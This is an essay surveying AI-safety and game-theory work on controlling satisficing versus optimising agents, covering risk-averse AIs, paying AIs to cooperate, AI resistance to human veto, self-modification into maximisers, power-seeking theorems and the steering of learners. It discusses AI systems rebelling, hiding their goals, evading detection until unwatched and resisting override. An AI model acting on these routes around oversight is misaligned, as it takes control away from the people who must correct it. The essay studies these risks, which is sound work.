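A picker takes any option that reaches the threshold, as Simon's decision-maker does. A reader's comment on the blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* points out that a picker's choice depends on the order in which it finds its options. For example, a tenant who chooses this way rents the first acceptable flat they view.

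A capped agent looks for the best option, but its utility (the value it places on a result) stops rising at the threshold. For example, a hiker filling a one-litre bottle wants as much water as it will hold but has no use for more.

A target agent maximises only its chance of reaching the threshold. It is like a traveller who needs £20 for the last train home and is no better off with £19 than with nothing.

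### The argument

The case for thinking that A can hold a satisficer more easily than an optimiser has five steps.

1. B's threshold is 20 units, and A reliably leaves it 20.
2. By its own standards, B therefore gains nothing from a twenty-first unit. In the deterrence condition, $dL>(1-d)g$, its gain $g$ is zero.
3. A then needs no particular chance of catching B and no particular penalty. Any small risk of ending up below 20 is enough to put B off growing, and even without that risk B has no reason to try.
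4. An optimiser always has something to gain, so A has to deter every step it could take, in every year it could take one.
5. Other things being equal, it therefore costs A less to keep a satisficer at 20 units than to keep an optimiser there.

There seems to be no standard published statement of this argument, but it follows fairly directly from the definitions.

The fourth step accounts for most of the difference in the resources A needs. If B is an optimiser, then even if A would punish it by taking all 20 of its units, A has to catch B about 5% of the time to deter it from taking a single unit, and more often when B could gain more. A can't reduce its monitoring later either, because an optimiser will go through any gate it finds open, while a satisficer with 20 units has no reason to.

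The third step works for capped agents and target agents but is weaker for pickers. Suppose B has 20 units and could take a field worth 10 more, with a 25% chance that A catches B and leaves it with nothing. A capped agent refuses, because it would risk its 20 units for 10 it has no use for. A target agent also refuses, because its chance of having 20 units would fall from 100% to 75%. But a picker that judges options by their average result might accept, because a 75% chance of 30 units averages 22.5, which is above its threshold.

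To rule this out, A has to catch the picker more than a third of the time, the same rate as for an optimiser. The picker is still less dangerous, because it doesn't go looking for the field and may settle on something harmless first. A can make this more likely by making the harmless options the easiest to find.

The argument also assumes that B stays a satisficer and knows when it has enough. Neither is certain, and *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer might turn itself into an optimiser.

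### Agents that value each extra unit less

The nearest published argument is in *Risk-Averse AIs*, a paper by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (2026) for the research organisation Forethought. They propose training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such a system would choose a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It could have any final goal, such as gaining knowledge or making paperclips, as long as it valued resources this way. If its goals turned out to be harmful, its developers could offer it a modest payment for cooperating, which it would often prefer to a small chance of a successful rebellion.

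For example, suppose B can keep 20 units for certain or rebel, which would give it all 100 units if it won and nothing if it lost. An optimiser that values every unit equally will rebel if its chance of winning is above 20%. If B's utility is the square root of its units, it will rebel only if its chance is above about 45%. A capped agent with a threshold of 20 won't rebel whatever its chance of winning. Risk aversion therefore gives A part of the advantage it would have over a satisficer.

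A reader commenting on *Risk-Averse AIs* made the same point about people, that workers who regard their pay as satisfactory are less likely to rebel than slaves. Another reader, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, objected that paying AI systems to cooperate removes the warning that a failed rebellion would give, so the first rebellion might come when nobody could stop it. The reply was that developers can also pay a system to reveal that it has harmful goals, which would be as good a warning and do no damage. This works only if the system believes it will be better off for confessing.

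It is also uncertain whether developers can instil this attitude. They can realistically train a system only on low-stakes choices, but they need it to be cautious when the stakes are enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* by training a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to be cautious in low-stakes gambles, then giving it choices with astronomically high stakes. It chose the safe option, "Cooperate", 2.45% of the time before training and between 46% and 67% of the time afterwards, depending on the training method.

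This is a large change, but even the most cautious version gambled in about a third of cases, and A most needs B to be cautious when the stakes are high. The experiment used a small model and hypothetical stakes, so it is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would act with a real chance to seize resources.

### What happens below the threshold

To keep control of a satisficer in this way, A has to guarantee it 20 units. If B harvests only 12, A has to give B 8 of its own.

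Suppose A instead takes 5 units from B, leaving it 15. B can accept the loss or raid A's storehouse, with a 10% chance of ending up with 20 units and a 90% chance of ending up with nothing. The raid would leave B with only 2 units on average, so an optimiser accepts the loss. A target agent raids, because that is its only chance of having 20 units.

The two agents do the reverse when B has 20 units and can gamble them for a 90% chance of getting 100.

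| | B has 20 units, and could gamble them on a 90% chance of 100 | B has 15 units, and could gamble them on a 10% chance of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Gambles | Refuses |
| Picker | Might do either | Finds neither option acceptable |
| Capped agent | Refuses | Refuses |
| Target agent | Refuses | Gambles |

A target agent below its threshold is also nearly impossible to deter. A could credibly threaten to take B's other 15 units, burn its barn and drive it off its land, but B already has no chance of having 20 units without the raid, so the threats give it no reason to hold back. A would have to stop the raid physically or give back the 5 units.

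The other two kinds are less reckless. A capped agent with 15 units behaves like an optimiser that can gain at most 5, so A can deter it from stealing 5 units by catching it more than a quarter of the time and then taking everything it has. A picker's behaviour is harder to predict when none of its options is acceptable. On Simon's account it keeps searching, so it may find gaps in A's fences that it had no reason to look for when it had enough.

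Some animals seem to gamble more readily when they are short of food. A small bird that hasn't stored enough energy by dusk may die overnight, so its chance of storing enough should matter more to it than the size of its average meal. In 1980, the biologist Thomas Caraco and colleagues let small birds called yellow-eyed juncos choose between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. Birds getting enough food to meet their needs tended to prefer the fixed number, while birds falling short tended to prefer the variable one.

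Later experiments on other species have given mixed results. The juncos lost nothing on average by gambling, whereas B would give up 15 units for a gamble worth 2. The junco experiment therefore supports the direction of the reversal but not its size. Few real agents are likely to be so fixed on a target that they see no difference between 15 units and nothing.

Still, A has reason for caution even if B is only close to a pure target agent. Taking one unit too many could turn B from an agent that never needed watching into one that no threat will deter, whereas the same mistake with an optimiser would only make it slightly poorer. If A doesn't know B's threshold exactly, it does better to leave B a few units more than B seems to need. An agent that merely values each extra unit less than the last is safer in this respect, because its behaviour doesn't change suddenly at any particular level.

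### Rewards and penalties that have no effect

A satisficer that has enough is also hard to motivate. Suppose A offers B, a satisficer, 5 units to dig a ditch. An optimiser would dig if the work uses up fewer than 5 units, but B already has 20 and has no use for 5 more.

Small penalties fail for the same reason. If B has 26 units and A fines it 5, it still has 21. A fine matters to B only if it exceeds 6 units. Above that, a capped agent minds a larger fine more, but to a target agent, losing 7 units is as bad as losing all 26. If a target agent is already willing to risk a fine of 7 for a minor offence, the threat of a larger fine won't deter it from a worse one.

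A could get its ditch by making part of B's 20 units depend on the work, for example by paying B 20 units if the ditch is finished by spring and 15 if it isn't. But this puts B at risk of falling below its threshold, and a target agent below its threshold might do something desperate, such as flooding A's fields to finish the ditch on time. It is therefore harder for A to keep B both contented and hard-working than to achieve either one alone.

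### Satisfying an AI system's cheap preferences

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, aims to make AI systems safer by keeping them content. Training may give a system wants that its developers never intended, and some of these may take very few resources to satisfy. If a system wants a grader to give its work a high score, for example, the developers can simply give it one. Redwood argues that developers should satisfy such wants as long as they don't catch the system undermining their control.

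The proposal compares these wants to hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger does little harm in a society where people can easily buy food.

Punishment alone could make things worse. In a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, developers penalise a system whenever they catch it cheating for reward, so it learns to avoid being caught. Eventually the developers see no misbehaviour, and the system is confident enough to take over. A system that already has the reward has much less reason to start cheating.

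Developers would find out how much is enough by offering the system a choice between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a bonus for good work, and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with some neutral outcome otherwise. They would adjust the payment until the system was indifferent between the two. The offer would have to be real, because a system that suspected a trick might not answer honestly.

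If all the system's unintended wants took few resources to satisfy, it would then have reason to rebel only if its chance of success were above 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep satisfying them. If it was 90% confident, it would need an 89% chance of success. If it was only 20% confident, a 20% chance would be enough. So the developers' reputation matters about as much as the amount they offer.

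Redwood Research also raises several objections, including that the system may try less hard once it has what it wants, like B with its ditch. The bonus is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the system still wants more, so developers have to choose how fully to satisfy the system. They could measure the loss of effort before relying on the method, and some further training might reverse it.

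A more serious problem arises if the system has larger ambitions too. Suppose 90% of its unintended motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for long-term power. Once it has its high scores, the wish for power may determine nearly everything else it does, although it would still avoid getting caught for fear of losing those scores. Similarly, a ruler who feeds the regime's opponents may give them more time to organise. Developers therefore need to know that nearly all of a system's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, which is much harder than finding one that is.

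Some wants are also harder to satisfy than they sound. A system that wants high scores for their own sake is easy to satisfy, but one that wants them as a way to influence future models isn't. A system may also hide what it wants if it expects that revealing it would make developers trust it less. When Redwood Research tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having such preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it declined to choose. It may have had no such wants, not known about them, or thought it shouldn't admit to them.

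Redwood Research doesn't claim that the method would control a system vastly more capable than people, which could be almost certain of winning. The proposal seems most useful for systems that mostly want to help, can't yet take over, and cut corners because they care too much about their scores. For those systems, it takes few enough resources to be worth testing, though nobody has yet shown that it works.

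### Does a satisficer mind being overruled?

An agent's attitude to being overruled may also depend on whether it has a threshold. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an optimiser has reason to resent human override whatever its goal is, as long as the goal takes time and the agent doesn't expect correction to help. Suppose B has a plan worth 50 units, and A has a 10% chance of stopping it and leaving B with nothing. A's power to intervene reduces the plan's expected value by 5 units, so B has a reason to make intervention less likely.

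Whether B acts on this depends on the price. In Clark's model, B's net gain from trying to influence A is

$$q\Delta-c-p(d'-d)$$

$q$ is the chance that the attempt works, $\Delta$ is how much of the loss B recovers if it does, and $c$ is what B gives up to make the attempt. $p$ is the chance that the attempt provokes A into stopping the plan, and $d'-d$ is how much worse that would be than the ordinary risk. (Here $d$ and $d'$ are losses, not chances of detection.) Suppose flattering A's officials works half the time, recovers 4 of the 5 units when it does, and requires B to give up 0.5 units. B then gains as long as the chance of provoking A is below about 3.3%. Above that, B does better to accept A's veto.

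Clark also tested whether AI models could derive this argument on their own. Eight models from different developers received the premises in neutral language, and six derived the whole argument in most of their attempts. This suggests the argument is easy to derive, but it doesn't show that any of the models would act on it. A single AI model scored all the answers, and the scoring wasn't blind.

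Clark accepts that the argument assumes a maximiser, and that a satisficer may never work out how much it loses to the veto. If B is a satisficer that needs only 20 units, a plan that averages 45 after allowing for A's veto is easily good enough, so B will go ahead without trying to influence anybody.

A capped agent or a target agent might still care about A's veto, depending on what A would leave it with. If A would leave B with nothing, the veto gives B a 10% chance of falling below its threshold, which either kind of agent has reason to reduce. If A would always leave B its 20 units, neither would lose anything by being overruled. A can therefore make its veto more acceptable to a satisficer by guaranteeing that B will still have enough after being overruled. A can guarantee this when B only needs grain, but not when B is an AI system that needs to stay switched on to have enough.

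Clark adds that some agents that don't maximise may still tend to seek power, citing work by Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli on agents whose decisions can be redirected towards different goals. For example, suppose B is a picker with three acceptable plans that leave A's veto in place and nine that begin by disabling it, because an agent that nobody can stop has more ways to reach 20 units. If B picks at random, it has a three in four chance of disabling the veto, even though it has no objection to it.

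## Do satisficers stay satisfied?

A can safely loosen its controls on a contented B only if B stays contented. An agent that can change how it makes decisions, such as an AI system able to edit its own code, might start as a satisficer and turn itself into an optimiser. Even a satisficer that never changes could surprise A, because many different outcomes may be good enough for it.

### Becoming an optimiser in order to have enough

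In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer often has a reason to change ("maximiser" is his word for an optimiser). His satisficer judges options by their average result and is content once the average it expects reaches a fixed level. If it wants nine paperclips, for example, a 90% chance of having made ten is enough.

A satisficer that is still short of its threshold could work out a plan for reaching it, which might be complicated. Or it could rewrite itself as an optimiser with the same goal and leave the planning to its new self. On average, an optimiser does at least as well as a satisficer would in its place, so rewriting itself, if that is easy, is the simpler way to reach the threshold.

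A reader of Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming an optimiser. Sally, who wants an average of nine paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5 on average. If she becomes an optimiser before the toss, she will hold out for ten, which raises her average to nine.

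Sally has this problem because she decides one step at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, she would plan to turn down the nine and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. But she would then behave exactly like an optimiser, at least in games where no easier strategy is good enough.

Other readers objected that the argument depends on how one defines a satisficer. An agent whose utility is capped at nine paperclips gains nothing from a tenth, so it has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a limit on its utility, and that the rest of the disagreement was about words.

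A capped agent can still want more control in order to be certain of what it has. Armstrong pictured one obsessively counting its paperclips. If B has 20 units and a 1% chance of losing them all, it gains 0.2 units on average by removing that risk, and A may be the largest risk B faces.

If A reliably leaves B its 20 units, B no longer needs to become an optimiser. But if B is a picker, becoming one is still consistent with its goal, since an optimiser would also have enough.

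### Penalties for changing

Armstrong's one exception is that a satisficer may do worse by becoming a maximiser if other agents penalise it specifically for being one. A dominating agent has good reason to do this, since a maximiser is harder to control. If A learned that B had become one, A would watch B more closely, block more of its options or punish it.

Suppose B expects 18 units as a satisficer and 22 as an optimiser, and that A will take everything if it discovers the change. If the chance of discovery is $d$, B averages $22(1-d)$ units by changing, which is below 20 whenever $d$ is above about 9%. Even a small chance of discovery therefore removes B's reason to change. (B would still be two units short, so A would do well to make up the difference.)

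However, A can see B's fields more easily than it can see how B makes decisions. If A punishes only growth, B loses nothing by becoming an optimiser, because an optimiser would anticipate the punishment and hold back whenever it outweighed the gain from growing. It would look just like a satisficer until A stopped watching. The exception therefore helps A only if A can inspect how B makes decisions or stop B from changing how it makes them. A company may be able to stop an AI system from editing its own code, but a state can't stop a rival government from changing how it decides.

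B might also stay a satisficer and create an optimiser to work for it. For example, it could hire a steward on commission, who would keep acquiring fields after B had enough. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought this was the more realistic danger, since the helper may continue unsupervised once its creator is content.

### Many ways of having enough

By 2015, Armstrong had decided that the real problem was that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. Suppose an agent needs to make one paperclip and can do so by pressing a button. Any plan that includes pressing the button reaches the threshold. The agent could press it and stop, as most people would expect, but it could also write a giant work of Harry Potter fan fiction first, turn itself into an optimiser for almost any goal, or send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese.

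A satisficer's goal gives it no reason to prefer strange plans or to avoid them. People who find satisficers reassuring usually assume that they will do as little as they can, but a designer has to build in that tendency separately.

### A satisficer that can have too much

Two 2017 posts by Armstrong, *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* and *Agents that don't become maximisers*, describe an agent that wants its average result to fall inside an interval. He called it a doubly bounded satisficer because, for this agent, an average above the interval is as bad as one below it.

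In one of his examples, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an average value between 4 and 6. One action will be removed at random, and the agent will choose between the other two. If it has to settle its choices in advance, it must pick one action from each of the three possible pairs, so it has eight possible policies.

An optimiser would take 5, 10 and 10 from the three pairs, which averages 8.3 and is too high, while always taking the smaller number averages 1.7 and is too low. Only two of the eight policies work, and both involve circular preferences. In one, the agent takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, for an average of 5. No optimiser would choose this way, because an optimiser ranks its options from best to worst. The agent could also wait to see which pair it faces, take the 5 whenever it can, and toss a coin when the choice is between 0 and 10.

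An ordinary satisficer can become an optimiser because exceeding its threshold still satisfies it. The doubly bounded agent usually can't, because optimising would take it over its upper limit. This protection depends on where the interval lies. In another of Armstrong's examples, the agent chooses between two numbers drawn at random from 0 to 1. It averages 1/2 if it chooses blindly and 2/3 if it takes the larger number. If it wants an average very close to 2/3, it has to behave almost exactly like an optimiser. A would therefore have to set B's upper limit well below the most B could achieve.

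If the doubly bounded agent can't rewrite itself, it might instead erase what it knows about the value of its options, so that it later chooses at random and gets a middling outcome.

The interval limits only the average, which is a more serious problem for A. Suppose B wants between 18 and 22 units on average. It could keep the 20 it has, or follow a plan that gives it all 100 units one time in five and nothing otherwise, which also averages 20. Armstrong accepted that his agent might combine an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency in this way, and that it "isn't really any better" than a satisficer. A commenter suggested limiting the spread of results as well as the average, which would rule out this gamble. Armstrong meant the design as a counterexample to the claim that nearly every self-modifying agent becomes a maximiser, and he didn't recommend building it.

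### Counting the goals that favour power

Alex Turner's 2021 argument applies even if the agent never changes. He defined a satisficer as an agent that picks with equal probability from all the options whose expected utility reaches its threshold. He then asked how often such an agent would gain power across the different goals it could have had. Gaining power here means keeping more outcomes within reach, which is the idea that POWER measures.

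Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the method with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can either let a ghost kill Pac-Man or escape and finish with a cherry or an apple. One of these three outcomes is worth 10 to the player, another 5 and the third 0. There are six ways to assign these values, called the permutations of the utility function. The satisficer below accepts any outcome worth at least 3.

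| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Optimiser's chance of dying | Satisficer's chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

The satisficer is certain to escape in two of the six cases, and in the other four it is equally likely to escape or die. Averaged over all six cases, both agents die one time in three.

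The two agents survive equally often because each outcome takes each value equally often, so a rule based only on values can't favour any outcome on average, whether it accepts "good enough" or requires "best". Survival is more likely only because it leads to two outcomes and death is one. If survival led to nine outcomes, both agents would survive nine times in ten.

### Other ways of deciding

Turner and Tadepalli traced the result to a property they call retargetability, which means that changing a setting, such as the value of the cherry, can redirect the agent's choice. Suppose each setting that makes the agent choose from a small set of outcomes can be matched with $n$ others that make it choose from a larger set, and no two settings share a match. Then at least $n$ times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller one. For the optimiser playing Pac-Man, $n$ is 2, because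 whenever it prefers death, swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes it prefer to live.

The same reasoning covers an agent that seeks the worst outcome, one that usually prefers better outcomes, one that takes the best of a few randomly drawn options, and one that picks at random from, say, the top tenth of its options. It doesn't cover an agent that heads for the ghost whatever its settings are.

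Picking a random outcome also differs from moving at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Reaching most outcomes takes skill, and a player that pressed buttons at random would soon run into a ghost.

Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect power-seeking to become more common as agents become more capable. They explain why with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects treasure in a temple. An early learning algorithm called DQN never found the way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have trained it to leave. A better algorithm that could explore three more rooms would leave the first room, which contains only a key, whenever a sword was worth more. By the same reasoning, a weakened B may stay within the limits A sets only because it can't find a way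 past them.

### Do these counts predict what trained agents will do?

The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that designers don't pick goals at random. In his example, someone can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Three of the four options harm her, so most ways of rearranging this person's values would favour harm, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her.

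Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes the options. The theorems suggest that most agents will avoid being switched off, because "off" is a single state that leads nowhere. Suppose a designer replaces it with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. Dreamland contains more possibilities than the outside world, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to enter it. Either real agents would do so, which gives designers an easy way to make them harmless, or they would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

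Even an agent that kept its options open wouldn't necessarily take power away from people. Thorstad notes that getting rid of people could remove some of an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

The best reply is in Turner and Tadepalli's own paper, published two years before Thorstad's. A training method is useful largely because people can point it at many different tasks, which makes it retargetable. Different rewards would probably give the trained agent different internal goals, much as changing what a person finds rewarding would change their priorities. On this view, the agents of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't yet learn complicated ways of gaining power. Turner and Tadepalli call the part about internal goals speculation, and Thorstad answers that it needs its own argument, since the theorems don't provide one.

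Thorstad seems right that the theorems can't give the probability that any particular agent will seek power. A designer needs only one safe goal, however many unsafe ones exist, but also has to get that goal into the agent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) criticises the common assumption that training a model on an objective produces a model that satisfies it, since errors in approximation, estimation and optimisation interfere. If training usually misses the intended goal by a little, most of the resulting goals will resemble it and the number of unsafe goals hardly matters. If training can miss by a lot, that number matters much more. Neither paper settles which is the case.

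The comparison between satisficers and optimisers matters more to A than the prediction does, and Thorstad's objection doesn't affect that comparison. If A knows nothing about B's goals, learning that B is a satisficer in Turner's sense makes A no safer. Satisficing makes B easier to control only if A knows what B needs, A can supply it, and B has some reason to prefer harmless ways of getting it.

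### Language models with a target to hold

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models stop at a target when asked to. In the simplest version, the model had to keep one quantity near a set level, much as a body regulates its temperature. At each step the quantity drifted up or down at random, and the model chose how much to add. It earned a small reward for each unit it added, but received a penalty of ten times the gap whenever the quantity was more than 10 units from the target. The experiment had ten runs of 100 steps for each of two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

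Both models mostly did this well, including by adding nothing when the level was already high enough. They did worse when they had to regulate two independent quantities. In some runs, a model kept one quantity near its target but pushed the other far above its own. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then drove the second more than 220 units too high, so a test of only 40 steps would have missed the failure.

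In its most extreme run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and continued this pattern, with a few interruptions, until it was adding more than 300 at a time. The quantity ended almost 11,000 units above its target. Near the end, the model was earning about 325 points per step for adding units and losing more than 100,000 for exceeding the target, and it had access to both figures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures resemble the behaviour of runaway optimisers. They also suggest a less sinister cause: the model may have been copying the pattern of its own recent actions. A series that rises by five each time fits this explanation well, since an optimiser trying to raise its score would have stopped. A would need a different remedy for each cause. Deterrence might restrain an optimiser, but no penalty will stop an agent that has ceased to respond to penalties, so A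 would have to limit what that agent can reach.

The experiment can't show how common such failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked out striking runs and gave no overall failure rates. Both models were small and are now old. The target was only in their instructions, which is a weaker test than training a model to be content with it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models with rewards that level off or fall once a model has enough, but they didn't try this. Zhang and colleagues trained models to be cautious about gambles, which is a related attitude, but the caution carried over only partly to much higher stakes. A developer who trained B to stop at 20 units would therefore need to test it with far more than 20 units within reach, and for much longer than 40 steps.

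## What does predicting a weaker agent let the stronger one do?

A stronger agent that has watched a weaker one long enough to predict its behavior can choose its own actions to get the response it wants. For example, a shopkeeper who knows that a customer always buys the second-cheapest wine can price the most profitable bottle second-cheapest. The shopkeeper then determines which wine the customer buys, even though the customer still chooses freely.

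### Committing first

Game theorists study this kind of steering with Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a course of action and a follower sees the commitment and responds. In the game below, A chooses up or down and B chooses left or right. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A plays down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

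If A and B choose at the same time, A plays up, because up gives it one unit more than down whatever B does. B can work this out, so it plays left. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives A 2 and B 1.

Now suppose A commits to down before B chooses. B does best to play right, so A gets 3 and B still gets 1. A promise to play down wouldn't be enough. Whatever B did, A would gain a unit by breaking the promise and playing up, so B would expect that and play left. Conitzer explains this in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016), using the same game with A's payoffs one unit lower.

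A can do better still by committing to odds. If A plays up 49% of the time and down 51%, B gets 0.51 on average from playing right and 0.49 from playing left. B plays right, and A averages 3.49. With exactly even odds, B has no preference, and game theorists usually assume that it then makes the choice A prefers, which gives A 3.5. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites a theorem by von Stengel and Zamir showing that, in most games, A can get as close as it likes to the same payoff without this assumption.

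A has to keep each draw secret until B has chosen. If B could see the draw, it would play left after up and right after down, and A would average only 2.5. Committing to even odds lowers B's average from 1 to 0.5, whereas B was no worse off when A committed to down.

Security services use the same idea. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes software that places checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and similar software that assigns US air marshals to flights. The schedules are random, so an attacker who watches for weeks can learn the odds but not tomorrow's schedule. Suppose A has one guard for two storehouses, and B could steal 10 units from the larger or 5 from the smaller. If the guard always stands at the larger one, B takes 5 units from the smaller. If the guard chooses at random each night, with a two-thirds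 chance of guarding the larger one and a one-third chance of guarding the smaller, B averages 3.3 units at either.

In the storehouse game, A loses whatever B gains. Conitzer points out that in constant-sum games like this one, the best odds to commit to are also A's equilibrium strategy, so A gains nothing by committing first. Committing first can therefore help A only when the two are not dividing a fixed total.

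A also has to know B's payoffs, while B only needs to see what A has committed to. Korzhyk and colleagues show that a leader with an accurate forecast never does worse than at equilibrium, but a small error can leave it much worse off. Suppose B actually gets 1.2 from up-left instead of 1. If A plays up and down equally often, B now averages 0.6 from left and 0.5 from right, so B plays left and A averages 1.5, less than the 2 it would have got without committing. If A had played down 60% of the time, B would still have played right and A would have averaged 3.4. A leader that is unsure of its forecast should leave a margin for error, which in this case lowers its average by only a tenth of a unit.

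### Steering an agent that learns

B may instead learn by trial and error, like the learner Brafman and Tennenholtz studied. Researchers judge such a learner by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action against the moves its opponent made. If B earned 40 units over 100 rounds and would have earned 55 by always playing left, its best single action, its regret is 15 units, or 0.15 per round. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever its opponent does.

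One common method, exponential weights, gives each action a weight that grows with what the action would have earned so far. The learner then picks an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, treats no regret as a minimum standard of rationality that simple algorithms can meet.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a strategist facing such a learner can always average very nearly its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to its odds first. They assume that each of the learner's actions is sometimes worth playing. The strategist plays those same odds in every round. The learner would build up regret if it kept responding badly, so it comes to play the best response. In the up-and-down game, A could therefore average nearly 3.5 without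 announcing anything.

Deng and colleagues also found that the strategist can't do lastingly better than its Stackelberg value if the game is constant-sum, if the learner has only two actions (as B does in the up-and-down game), or if the learner has a stronger guarantee called no swap regret.

### Exploiting a long memory

A strategist can sometimes do much better against a mean-based learner, which nearly always plays the action that would have earned it the most so far. Exponential weights is one such method. The learner is like a diner who chooses restaurants by their all-time average rating, and so keeps avoiding one that was terrible for years but has a new chef.

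The game below is the example Deng and colleagues use, with 0.1 in place of an amount that they make very small.

| | B plays left | B plays middle | B plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **A plays down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A's Stackelberg value is 0. If A commits to playing down more than half the time, B plays middle and A loses 2. If A commits to playing down half the time or less, it can't average more than 0 whatever B does.

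Suppose instead that A plays up for 500 rounds and then down for 500. For simplicity, B always plays the action with the best record.

1. In the first 500 rounds, B plays left and A gets nothing. By the end, left has a record of 50 units, right has 0 and middle has −500.
2. In the next 50 rounds, B keeps playing left and loses a unit each time, until left's record has fallen to 0.
3. In the last 450 rounds, B plays right and A gets 2 units each time. Middle would now pay B one unit per round, but its bad record keeps B away until the game is over.

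A earns 900 units, or 0.9 per round, in a game where no commitment could earn it more than 0. B ends with 0 units and has no regret, because no single action would have earned it more.

Sellers could use the same weakness. Hartline describes a 2018 result by Mark Braverman and colleagues about a seller who deals repeatedly with a mean-based buyer. By changing the terms over time, the seller can take almost everything the goods are worth to the buyer, more than an ordinary monopolist could get.

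### Learning rules that limit the exploitation

Swap regret detects what happened to B in this game. To calculate it, B groups the rounds by the action it played, then checks for each group whether another action would have earned more. In the 450 rounds when B played right, middle would have earned it 450 units. B's swap regret is therefore 450, although its ordinary regret is zero.

If B's swap regret per round shrinks towards zero, A can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. In the rounds where B plays right, A uses some mix of moves. Because B's swap regret is small, right must be nearly B's best response to that mix. A could have committed to the same mix, so its average in those rounds is no higher than its Stackelberg value, apart from an amount that shrinks over time. The same is true of the rounds where B plays left or middle, and so of the whole game.

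*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) adds that against any learner without this protection, a strategist can get more than its Stackelberg value in at least one game. B can get the protection without knowing A's goals or plans. Hartline describes a method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour that turns any no-regret learner into one with no swap regret.

The guarantee limits A's gain but doesn't stop A from steering B. In the up-and-down game, A still averages nearly 3.5 and B only about 0.5. The guarantee can also take a very long time to work. In one of Hartline's examples, the wrong action lowers B's payoff by a tiny amount but gives A a whole unit. If B loses 0.01 units each time it takes that action, a regret of just 0.005 per round is enough to let A average half a unit above its Stackelberg value. Games with hidden information or several moves in sequence can require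 stronger guarantees.

B may be better off when the stronger agent faces other learners too. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a strategist facing two no-regret learners gets less than its Stackelberg value, which can't happen when it faces only one. The strategist can still guarantee a different value, which takes into account that the learners' actions may become correlated.

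### Knowing the rule without knowing how to use it

Even if A knows exactly how B learns, A may be unable to work out the best way to exploit B. How hard this is depends on the game, as Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis found in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024).

In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the stronger agent A has an exact best plan if the weaker agent B learns by a continuous-time version of exponential weights. A should choose its actions with the same probabilities throughout, and it can calculate those probabilities efficiently. In total, A gains at most $\ln(m)/\eta$ more than the equilibrium value, where $m$ is the number of actions B has and $\eta$ is how quickly B learns. With three actions and a learning rate of 0.1, that is about 11 units however long the game lasts. When the game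 has separate rounds, A can sometimes gain more, up to about 50 extra units over 1,000 rounds at the same learning rate if payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

For other games, Assos and colleagues proved that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the maximum against a learner that always plays the action with the best record. The proof assumes that P is not equal to NP, a standard but unproven assumption that certain problems have no fast general solution. They leave open whether an efficient method could come close enough that the shortfall per round vanishes in long games. A can do well without the best possible plan, as the example of 500 rounds of up followed by 500 of down shows.

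### Predicting B in a new situation

A usually has to infer B's rule from B's past behaviour, and any new measure A takes may put B in a situation it has never faced. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far past behaviour determines what an agent will do in new conditions.

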